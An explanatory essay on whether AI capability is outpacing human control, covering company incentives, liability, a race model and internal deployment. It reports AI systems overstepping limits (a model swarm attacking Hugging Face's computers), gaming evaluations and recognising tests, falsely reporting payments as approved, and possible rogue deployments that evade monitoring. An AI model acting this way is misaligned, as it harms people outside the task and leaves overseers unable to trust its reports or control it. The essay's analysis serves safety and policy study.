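# Whether AI Development Is Outpacing Human Control, and What Company Caution Shows

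## What control means and why company caution seems reassuring

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can direct an AI system, see what it is doing, stop it and correct it. A few companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models now write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Researchers, officials and the companies' own staff disagree about whether human control is keeping up with AI development. The disagreement sharpened in 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's models attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited that incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and warned that progress could "outrun our ability to understand and control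 these systems".

Many people are reassured when AI companies delay a model, limit who may use it or cancel it. A company with a reputation to protect has an obvious motive to do so. Such deployment caution is different from control. A garage that refuses to sell a car with bad brakes has behaved well, but the brakes are still bad. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. The first two depend on technical skill, so a company can make good decisions about holding models back and still be poor at training them or looking inside them.

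Control research is work meant to improve the techniques for controlling AI. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (reading a model's internal workings), monitoring, and secure testing.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts. Development has overlapping stages, and a company can hold back at any of them.

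In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a huge amount of text, images and other data, and a computer adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, until the model predicts that data well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The root of the control problem is that nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, so an engineer cannot remove unwanted behaviour by finding and deleting a line of code. A company that wants to hold back at this stage can decline to start a training run, or start a smaller one.

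In reinforcement learning, the next stage, developers give the model tasks and reward it for completing them. People judge some of the answers, and programs check others, such as those in mathematics or code. The model can learn the wrong lesson from these rewards. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

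Reinforcement learning also matters for safety because the model often acts during it. Much of this training now aims to produce agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Developers therefore run it inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that responsible training of frontier models should have no live internet access. A model can therefore cause trouble before the company decides whether to sell it, and the company can respond by pausing training. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, when it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

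Developers alternate between training a model and testing it. They check what it can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers, and how reliably it does what they intend. If it fails, they can train it more or take it no further. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

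The next stage is internal use, when the company's own staff use the model, including for research on later models. The model gets wider access at this stage. OpenAI's employees can connect an internal model to the wider internet, the company's chat system and its code, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A company can be cautious by limiting which staff use the model, which tools it gets and what it may do without permission. Outsiders rarely learn much about this stage.

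A company releases a model by making it available to customers or the public through an app, through a connection for other companies' software, or as a file of weights that anyone can download. The company can delay the release, limit it to a few customers, or drop it, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. After release, the company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

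Some companies tie these decisions to a safety framework, a written policy that matches levels of capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. The company will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to deploy it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI law. Its signatories run lighter checks throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment, at a minimum before they put the model on the market.

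### The four parts of control

Suppose the manager of a small firm gives an AI agent access to the company bank account and asks it to deal with the month's invoices.

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to pay only invoices under £500 that a colleague has approved. She can **direct** the agent if it pays those invoices and no others. If it pays every invoice because it treats an empty inbox as success, it is capable but badly directed.

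**Observing** a model means being able to tell from the outside what it is doing and why. How well people can do this is called monitorability. For example, someone who checks an AI agent's payment record should be able to tell which payments it made and why. If the record reads "approved" beside an invoice that nobody approved, she cannot rely on it. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes its intention to cheat into its working notes, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the company's own system, which starts with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review that model's reasoning and actions, and the system alerts a person if something seems to need intervention.

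**Stopping** means that if the manager presses a button after forty of the hundred payments have been made, the other sixty do not go out. At the scale of an AI laboratory, this takes some engineering. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The switch is built into the systems that run the models, so it does not depend on each research team having built its own.

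To **correct** a mistaken payment, the manager gets the money back from the supplier and then changes the agent's setup so that the mistake does not happen again next month. She may manage only one of these. For example, she may recover the money but never find out why the agent paid it, or fix the agent when the money can no longer be recovered.

Official definitions divide control up a little differently. The Commission's chapter describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Observation is missing from that list, but the other abilities depend on it, since people will not stop or correct what nobody has noticed. Some writers, including Bengio and colleagues, reserve the phrase for a much worse case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A report listed among Apollo Research's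 *All Governances Papers* also found that existing definitions vary. Some concern lost direction or oversight, and others concern whether recovery is possible.

Loss of control can be treated as a matter of degree. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research settings. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 4 includes widespread incidents or measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures do not work, and the harm is large. Someone who says "we are losing control of AI" may mean level 2, but a listener who thinks they mean level 5 will find the claim absurd.

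### The reassuring argument

Set out in steps, the comfort that people draw from company caution looks like this:

1. Uncontrolled AI is bad for the business of the company that makes it.
2. AI companies know this.
3. Companies therefore hold back what they cannot control.
4. So the AI that exists is under control.

It is reasonable to start from the argument that companies have their own motives to keep AI under control. Few customers would keep an agent that emptied their bank account, and even people alarmed about AI largely accept that companies want to avoid harm. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein argues that AI companies are releasing technologies that can evade human control, but he also writes of the major firms that "None of them want to be responsible for disaster."

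Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Economic reasoning tests premise 1, because a disaster can hurt a firm and still cost it less than falling behind its rivals would. Amodei, who runs such a firm, writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Testimony and surveys test premise 2. Company leaders say openly that control matters, and OpenAI states that its ability to understand, align and secure its models must stay ahead of their capabilities. Premise 3 is about conduct, so the test is companies' records of delays, promises kept or broken, and money spent on safety. GPT-6.1 Astra counts in premise 3's favour. However, Goldstein complains that the industry in effect grades "its own homework", which makes it hard to know how many models should have been held back but were not.

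Statement 4 is about the models themselves, so evidence about companies' motives can't settle it. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that test whether models follow instructions and from reports of incidents in which they did not. Measurements of how fast capability is growing help in judging whether statement 4, if true this year, will still be true next year.

There is also a gap between premise 3 and statement 4, because "hold back" could mean either keeping a model from the public or not building it at all. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under that policy, the withheld models would still exist, and the company's own staff might use them every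 day. A company also can't hold back a model for being uncontrolled if it doesn't recognise the problem, and its tests may miss things. Premises 1 to 3 could therefore all be true and statement 4 false. They do support the weaker claim that companies try not to sell models they know they cannot control, which would still be worth having.

### Three meanings of "outpacing"

People who say that AI is outpacing human control may be making any of three claims.

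- **A growing gap:** the capability of AI models is rising faster than methods of control are improving.
- **A present shortfall:** control is already too weak for the models that exist today.
- **Too little time:** people will not be able to fix the problems before those problems become severe.

Three riverside towns, each behind a flood wall, show how these can differ. The river stands for the demands that AI models place on control, and the wall stands for the methods people have for meeting them. In each town, the crew can raise the wall by 1 cm a day, or take thirty days to dig a spillway that ends the danger. Water wrecks houses when it is 50 cm above the top of the wall.

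In Town A, the top of the wall is 100 cm above the river. The river is rising 2 cm a day and the crew is raising the wall 1 cm a day, so the river is gaining, but the streets will stay dry for a hundred days. That gives the crew plenty of time to build the spillway.

Town B has 10 cm of water coming over its wall. The river has stopped rising, and in ten days the wall will be high enough to hold it back, before any house is lost. The town has a shortfall now, but the gap is not growing.

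Town C has too little time, though it looks the safest. Its wall is 20 cm above a river that isn't rising, so today it has neither a shortfall nor a growing gap. But a storm due in ten days will raise the river by 100 cm, and neither the wall nor the spillway can be ready by then. In AI, the storm would be a sudden jump in capability, for instance once models do most of the work of building their successors.

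The comparison to a river and a wall makes the real case look easier to measure than it is. The heights of a river and a wall can be measured in the same units, but nobody has a common unit for AI capability and human control.

People in the debate hold these claims separately. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that alignment was unsolved and that developers were already struggling with models that did what they were told rather than what was wanted. But it argued that time was not short, because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That reason no longer holds. Amodei reported in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His warning combines a growing gap with too little time: he worries that within six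 to twelve months a misaligned swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers. OpenAI's warning is more conditional. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, but that without sufficient safeguards it could advance AI faster than people can understand or supervise.

What company caution can achieve depends on which claim is true. Cancelling a release protects customers from a present shortfall, but it doesn't stop a gap from growing if training continues at the same speed in private. To address a growing gap or a shortage of time, Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safeguards can catch up, without halting development. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment.

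## Whether profit gives firms reason to keep AI under control

People who are reassured by company caution assume that a company that makes uncontrolled AI will lose money. If this is true, nobody has to trust the character of AI executives, because a selfish firm would be as careful as a decent one. As with cars, medicines and other products that can hurt people, profit tends to make firms careful about harms that their customers notice and that the firm itself pays for. How well profit protects people from badly controlled AI depends on how many of the potential harms meet those conditions.

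### Why careless firms might lose money

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. They think it may transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

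According to Narayanan and Kapoor, customers give firms a reason to keep AI under control. Businesses buy AI agents to get work done, and an agent that misreads its instructions makes mistakes that cost them money. Badly controlled AI is therefore too error-prone to sell, however impressive it looks in a demonstration. Customers also hand over responsibility gradually, so a manager who finds that an agent has paid unapproved invoices will not let it run the payroll. In passages of their essay that a reader copied out on the annotation site Hypothes.is, they argue that an AI system that takes commands too literally or lacks common sense would fail in low-stakes work long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

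In a Hard Fork podcast interview quoted in the blog post *AI Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan uses the history of cars as a model for what happens next with AI. For the first several decades, people treated car safety as the driver's responsibility. Once the public began to hold manufacturers responsible, every crash brought bad publicity for the company that had built the car. Very unsafe designs stopped making business sense, and carmakers came to compete on safety.

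Carmakers wanted profit just as much before this change as after it. The difference was in who got the blame, and once that was settled, governments could set standards too. Even the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, which criticizes the old system of car regulation, grants that some of the rules, including those on seat belts, reduced deaths. Narayanan also sees a role for regulation alongside markets. In an interview with O'Reilly, a technology publisher, he said safety was "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions".

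*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, disputes the idea that customers extend trust slowly. It argues that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption and that careful ones matter much less. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a medical prediction tool, but in a study the paper cites, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the paper says this mostly bypassed the hospitals. It also points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours in 2025. The company took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

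The Grok case shows that customers will forgive a lot, although an offensive chatbot does most of its users no harm. Customers have more reason to object to an agent that loses their money, and in that case Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is hard to fault. The argument applies to errors that buyers notice and that harm them.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's effect on jobs has so far looked normal for a new technology. But he thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because new models gain abilities, some of them dangerous, that nobody specifically built into them. A carmaker that adds a bigger engine, by contrast, knows roughly what new danger it has created.

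### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars are the best test of the argument because AI already controls a dangerous machine and competing firms have taken different approaches. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Cruise, which General Motors owned, with Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her along the street. California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023) reported that rivals generally blamed Cruise's troubles on growing too fast, before its technology was ready. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

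Waymo kept growing. By May 2024 it was selling 50,000 rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and part of Los Angeles, according to Fortune (2024), and in March 2025 it began carrying passengers in Austin. In a passage copied on Hypothes.is, Narayanan and Kapoor write that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, and that safety also contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving project.

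That is probably right about Cruise, but two or three firms are a small sample, and Waymo had other advantages. It had started as a Google project fifteen years before Fortune's article, and Alphabet could afford to wait. Tesla may not fit the pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor say it remains to be seen how much Tesla's attitude to safety will hurt the company. Analysts at Morningstar, an investment research firm, forecast that Tesla would start slowly because its software would not be ready, but would still overtake Waymo's share of the ride-hailing market by the end of the decade (Carrier Management, 2025). If they are right, a firm can put an unready product on the road, fall behind for a few years and still overtake a more cautious rival.

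Cruise was also punished mainly by a state regulator, which could take its cars off the road, before passengers had the chance to abandon it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that self-driving companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly unless there is both enough government regulation and clear industry standards. The AI Futures Project points out that AI labs are not heavily regulated, and that nothing in particular stops them from using their newest models immediately. Cruise's case is therefore good evidence that careless firms suffer where a regulator issues licences, but weaker evidence about industries without licensing.

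Waymo's record since then shows that a careful firm can still make mistakes when it has every reason to avoid them. Carrier Management reports that officials in Austin often saw Waymo's cars ignore police officers' hand signals and drive into danger. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a federal investigation, reported in 2026, into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. It issued a recall. Officials in Austin reported that incidents continued after an earlier software update.

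Commercial pressure can also make a careful firm less cautious. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Phil Koopman suggested that Waymo had become more aggressive, perhaps because it needed good news to justify further investment. He offered Cruise as a warning of what might happen if Alphabet pushed Waymo to expand too fast.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has a more ambitious hope for competition, which he calls a "race to the top". He expects that if one leading company adopts a strict safety practice and does well, its rivals will look bad until they copy it. Customers will ask for the practice, and engineers will prefer to work where it exists. On this view, a safety-minded company does more good by competing at the frontier than by staying out, because only a serious competitor can pressure the others to follow.

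Amodei also warns of a race to the bottom, and the two views are consistent. A company gains by copying a rival's safety practice if customers can see it and it takes little time or money, but it has much less reason to copy one that causes months of delay and that customers won't hear about.

Will Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This makes sense for everyday alignment, because chatbots that ignore their instructions irritate customers. Training a model to follow instructions both attracts customers and makes the model safer. But a firm gets no such reward for making a model behave well in situations no customer has encountered, such as running unsupervised inside the company's own research systems.

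*The AI safety paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that in the long run the most competitive AI company will be the one the public trusts. But it also criticizes companies for lobbying to weaken safety requirements, and says that in several important cases the promised race to the top has become a race to the bottom. A company worried about surviving the next two years may not give much weight to the long-run benefit of public trust.

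*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a harsher judgment. It acknowledges that Anthropic pioneered voluntary safety commitments, but says the company changes them at the last minute when it finds it cannot meet them. It argues that Anthropic looks careful because observers compare it with other AI companies, when they should compare it with firms in normal industries. If so, even the clear leader in a race to the top might not have very high safety standards.

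### Harm to people outside the deal

A firm has reason to care about its customers' losses because customers can leave, but it has less reason to care about harm to people who never bought anything from it. Economists call such harm an externality, and factory smoke is the usual example. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that companies building AI have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of harm spread thinly across society, such as damage to public information or political institutions.

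An AI agent could also please its customer by harming someone else. If it finishes a job quickly by breaking into another company's computer, the customer may only notice that the job is finished. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company outside the test, happened during testing, so there was no customer to put off. This is a particular problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say in a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project that they see AI's risks as arising mainly from deployment and much less from development. Market discipline depends on customers' buying decisions, so it does little to prevent harm that a model does before anyone has bought it.

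The standard reply is that courts can make firms pay for the harm they cause. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, points out that no American law shields software as such from liability. Snap, for example, lost an appeal over a filter in its app that showed the user's speed, which people had used while driving, with gruesome results. Apple paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over its iPhone battery software.

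*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than what is common. A firm could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Ignoring a voluntary standard, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, could therefore count against a company.

Liability has an upper limit, though, because a company cannot pay more than it has. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Ryan Baker, 2026) quotes Ball's example of someone using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. A lawsuit would bankrupt Anthropic, worth $800 billion in the example, long before the victims had recovered their losses. Ball concludes that the company has little incentive to prevent such a catastrophe if prevention costs it real money today.

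Baker thinks Ball is right about the structure of the problem but that "little incentive" is too vague, since AI companies do have some reason to avoid catastrophe. By Ball's figures, a precaution that lowered the chance of the attack by one percentage point would save the world $50 billion on average (1% of $5 trillion), but would save the company at most $8 billion (1% of everything it owns). A company that cared only about profit would therefore buy the precaution for $5 billion but not for $20 billion, even though the world would save more than either price.

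Liability can give a firm a strong reason to prevent damage up to roughly what the firm is worth. It gives no added reason to prevent damage beyond that, and the worst cases of lost control could cause such damage.

### Failures that buyers cannot see

Buyers can tell whether an AI agent is slow or makes arithmetic mistakes, but they will find it much harder to tell whether it would behave differently if it thought nobody was checking. Amanda Askell, in *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems*, lists market pressure, liability law and regulation as the usual incentives to make products safe. These work less well when the seller knows more about the product than everyone else. She argues that competition could then lead firms to spend less on safety than would be best for society.

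With AI, the seller may not know either, because its own tests can miss things. An honest company's reputation is then only as reliable as those tests.

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to measure the rate of a rare failure, even one that happens in public. The R Street Institute says that self-driving cars are far safer than human drivers, while David Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, says that nobody knows. Koopman calculated that Waymo, at the rate it was then driving, might need 20 years without a death to prove it was no worse than the average American driver. That wait gets shorter as the fleet grows, but nobody can wait for enough AI catastrophes to measure how often they happen.

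Outside inspection is the natural remedy. People who know nothing about brakes can buy safe cars if someone competent tests the brakes and publishes the results. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that AI companies should document how they manage risk, and that greater openness could both improve safety and reduce costs. Inspectors still face a problem with frontier models, which may recognise when they are being inspected.

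### The firm that stops alone

Even a company that knows its next model is dangerous, and would gladly stop work on it, may carry on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the dilemma that a company stopping by itself loses its business. Its customers and investors move to competitors that did not stop, leaving the world with much the same danger and one fewer cautious company.

*Artificially incautious* (2026) calls it peculiar that the inventors of advanced AI are anxious about it and press ahead anyway. Each of them could sincerely want everyone to stop and still think it pointless to stop alone, which would explain the apparent hypocrisy. An article on the legal website Lawfare warns that one frontier company's irresponsible practices could also spread to others, because competitive pressure weakens their incentives to behave responsibly.

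The dilemma is weaker for small sacrifices. A company that delays a release by a month loses something but stays in business, and firms do make sacrifices of that size. Whether such a delay shows that the firm can control the model is a separate question.

One reassuring argument is that reckless companies are probably badly run and will fail before they can build anything dangerous. Cruise fits that pattern. The If Anyone Builds It supplement responds that the more cautious companies are reckless too, so they could cause a disaster even if the incompetent ones fail.

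Amodei's proposals for pacing would bind all the leading companies at once, so that none has to stop alone. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still think that people and organisations will adapt to AI more slowly than its capabilities improve, and that this will set the pace of change. They also expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, one firm's restraint cannot protect the public from another firm's model. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part.

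In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that controlling AI poorly would be bad for business. Their 2026 essay moves somewhat away from relying on company caution. It gives reasons to prepare for models that someone has failed to control or has misused, whatever the incentives were.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the dilemma into a small mathematical model. They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, long before the present companies were competing, so it describes a race in general. It works like this:

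- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The number of teams is n.
- Each team has a level of capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
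- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is small, skimping can easily decide the race.

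In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team on average, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is s × e. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × s × e/μ.

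The cut also makes the team's AI more likely by ε to cause a disaster if the team would have won anyway. That case has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

Teams will keep cutting as long as the gain is larger than the cost. They stop when the two are equal, which happens at

s = μ/(n × e)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

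If two teams begin with complete safety, with μ = 1 and e = 1, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. The better odds raise its expected payoff by 0.01, and the added risk of disaster lowers it by only 0.005, so the team makes the cut. Its rival reasons in the same way. They keep undercutting each other until s = 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut would both be 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

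This result is a numerical example of Russell's dilemma. At s = 0.5, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete safety. But a team that returned to complete safety alone would expect less than 0.25.

With four teams, the formula gives s = 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. An extra rival makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. That makes cutting safety less risky for the team, though no more useful.

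If there are again two teams, but they mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the formula gives s = 1 and the chance of disaster is zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between the teams or merging them into joint projects.

That zero depends on ignorance, however. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

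| Race | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Four teams, e = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Four teams, e = 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on safety because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When every team's capability is public, the leader's level of safety depends on its margin over the second team. The second team will cut its own safety to overtake if the leader takes so many precautions that the gap is easy to close. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk. If the two are almost level, the leader takes almost no precautions.

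In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were in effect ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish their models' scores on the same tests, so the last column seems closer to today's situation.

These percentages are not forecasts, and some of the assumptions behind them are harsh. One is that there is only one prize, whereas in the actual market several companies sell similar models and the second-best company can make a great deal of money. That should lower e. But if a company believed that the first firm to automate AI research would leave everyone else behind, it would again face something like the original race.

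The model also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, but Rinehart argues that some of it makes a better product. To the extent that he is right, firms will do that work without any encouragement. Cutting safety also adds very little to a team's chance of winning if luck decides the race, or if one team is so far ahead that the others cannot catch up. In the model, each team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, which overstates what real companies know.

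The model also has no courts or regulators. A team that causes a disaster gets 0, and so does everyone else. It is easy to add a penalty, d, that falls only on the team responsible. The same reasoning as before then gives

s = (d + μ(1 + d)/n)/(e + d)

again with a maximum of 1. If d is 0, this is the original formula. Suppose that μ and e are both 1, and that the penalty is as large as the prize for winning, so that d is also 1. With two teams, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero. With four, it falls from 75% to 25%.

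A large enough penalty could therefore do much of what the optimists expect the market to do. But a company that has staked everything on winning has nothing left to pay a fine the size of the prize, as in Ball's example of the $5 trillion attack. A regulator can avoid this problem by acting before the disaster, while the company still has a business to lose, as California did when it took Cruise's cars off the road.

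## What a withheld or delayed model can prove

Some companies hold models back even though a rival may gain from it. But even when a company delays a model because it sincerely wants to avoid harm, it is hard to tell from the delay whether the company can control the model. A chief executive can decide on a delay in an afternoon, but cannot ensure by decree that the laboratory learns how to control the model by a set date.

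In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many staff at the two companies doubted that anyone could safely release their strongest models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models.

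### Three decisions and a skill

A company that worries about a model can decline to sell it, keep its own staff from using it, or stop training it. It can take any one of these steps without the others, and it may or may not know how to make the model safe, whatever it decides.

Companies often use models they do not sell. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release the model it called Model 2, but its staff used it "heavily" for coding and other work. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, at least six weeks before the company announced it.

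Withholding a model from sale removes some dangers. Strangers cannot misuse it, and the company can identify and watch the employees who still use it. But a model inside the company may have more power to do harm. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts a public chatbot, which cannot run code on the company's servers, with an internal research system that might be able to. Delaney and colleagues add that internal models may have access to training systems and security controls, and that staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety filters.

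The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers agents in use inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR judged that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet have made one that would stand up well to security and monitoring.

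A company could also do the reverse and sell a model as a chatbot while forbidding its own staff to connect it to their research computers, where a mistake might spoil the next model's training.

Stopping training is a separate decision from withholding or delaying a release. When OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold in the summer of 2026, it was also preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such a pause leaves earlier models on sale and in use, and the trained weights stay on the company's computers. METR pointed out in *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment* that a company can end the risks of a public service by switching it off, but thieves can still steal the weights of a model that nobody is training or using.

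Finally, restraint is a poor measure of how well a company can make its models safe. A company might refuse to sell a model, use it or keep training it because it has no idea how to make it safe, while a company that knew exactly how could do all three.

### Other reasons for holding a model back

A company may delay a model because people could misuse it, even if the model follows its instructions perfectly. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and criminals could have used that ability. A delay alone therefore doesn't prove that a model misbehaved.

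OpenAI's Astra models show the contrast between concerns about capability and concerns about control. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two separate developments as signs of growing risk: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The second was largely a worry about capability, and OpenAI later planned a broad release with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The later GPT-6.1 Astra raised a question of control, since OpenAI's concerns included whether the model stayed within what its users had authorised.

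Ordinary business reasons can also keep a model off the market, and outsiders could look for different signs of each:

| Reason for holding the model back | What it implies about control | Outside evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not reliably do what it should | The company's methods fall short | Failed tests that outsiders can repeat; limits on staff as well as customers; retraining before release |
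| Customers might misuse it | Very little | Release of the same model to vetted customers; few limits on staff |
| It costs too much to run | Nothing | A later release at a higher price, or in a smaller version |
| It performs poorly | Nothing by itself | Scores close to those of the model already on sale; little use by staff |
| It might embarrass the company | Something, if the cause is bad behaviour | Changes to its tone or refusals; a recent scandal |
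| Lawyers fear a lawsuit or a regulator | Little by itself | Release in some countries and not others; a change of plan after a court ruling |
| Selling it would help competitors | Nothing | Heavy use inside the company for AI research |

Delaney and colleagues raise the possibility in the last row. Companies may become more reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because those models would speed up rivals' research too.

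Whether a company restricts its own staff's use of a model is probably the most useful clue, because a company worried only about what customers might do with it has little reason to restrict its researchers. The clue isn't conclusive, since a company may let staff use a badly behaved model if it decides it can monitor the model closely enough. An innocent reason for withholding a model isn't conclusive either. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. But in the same risk report, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

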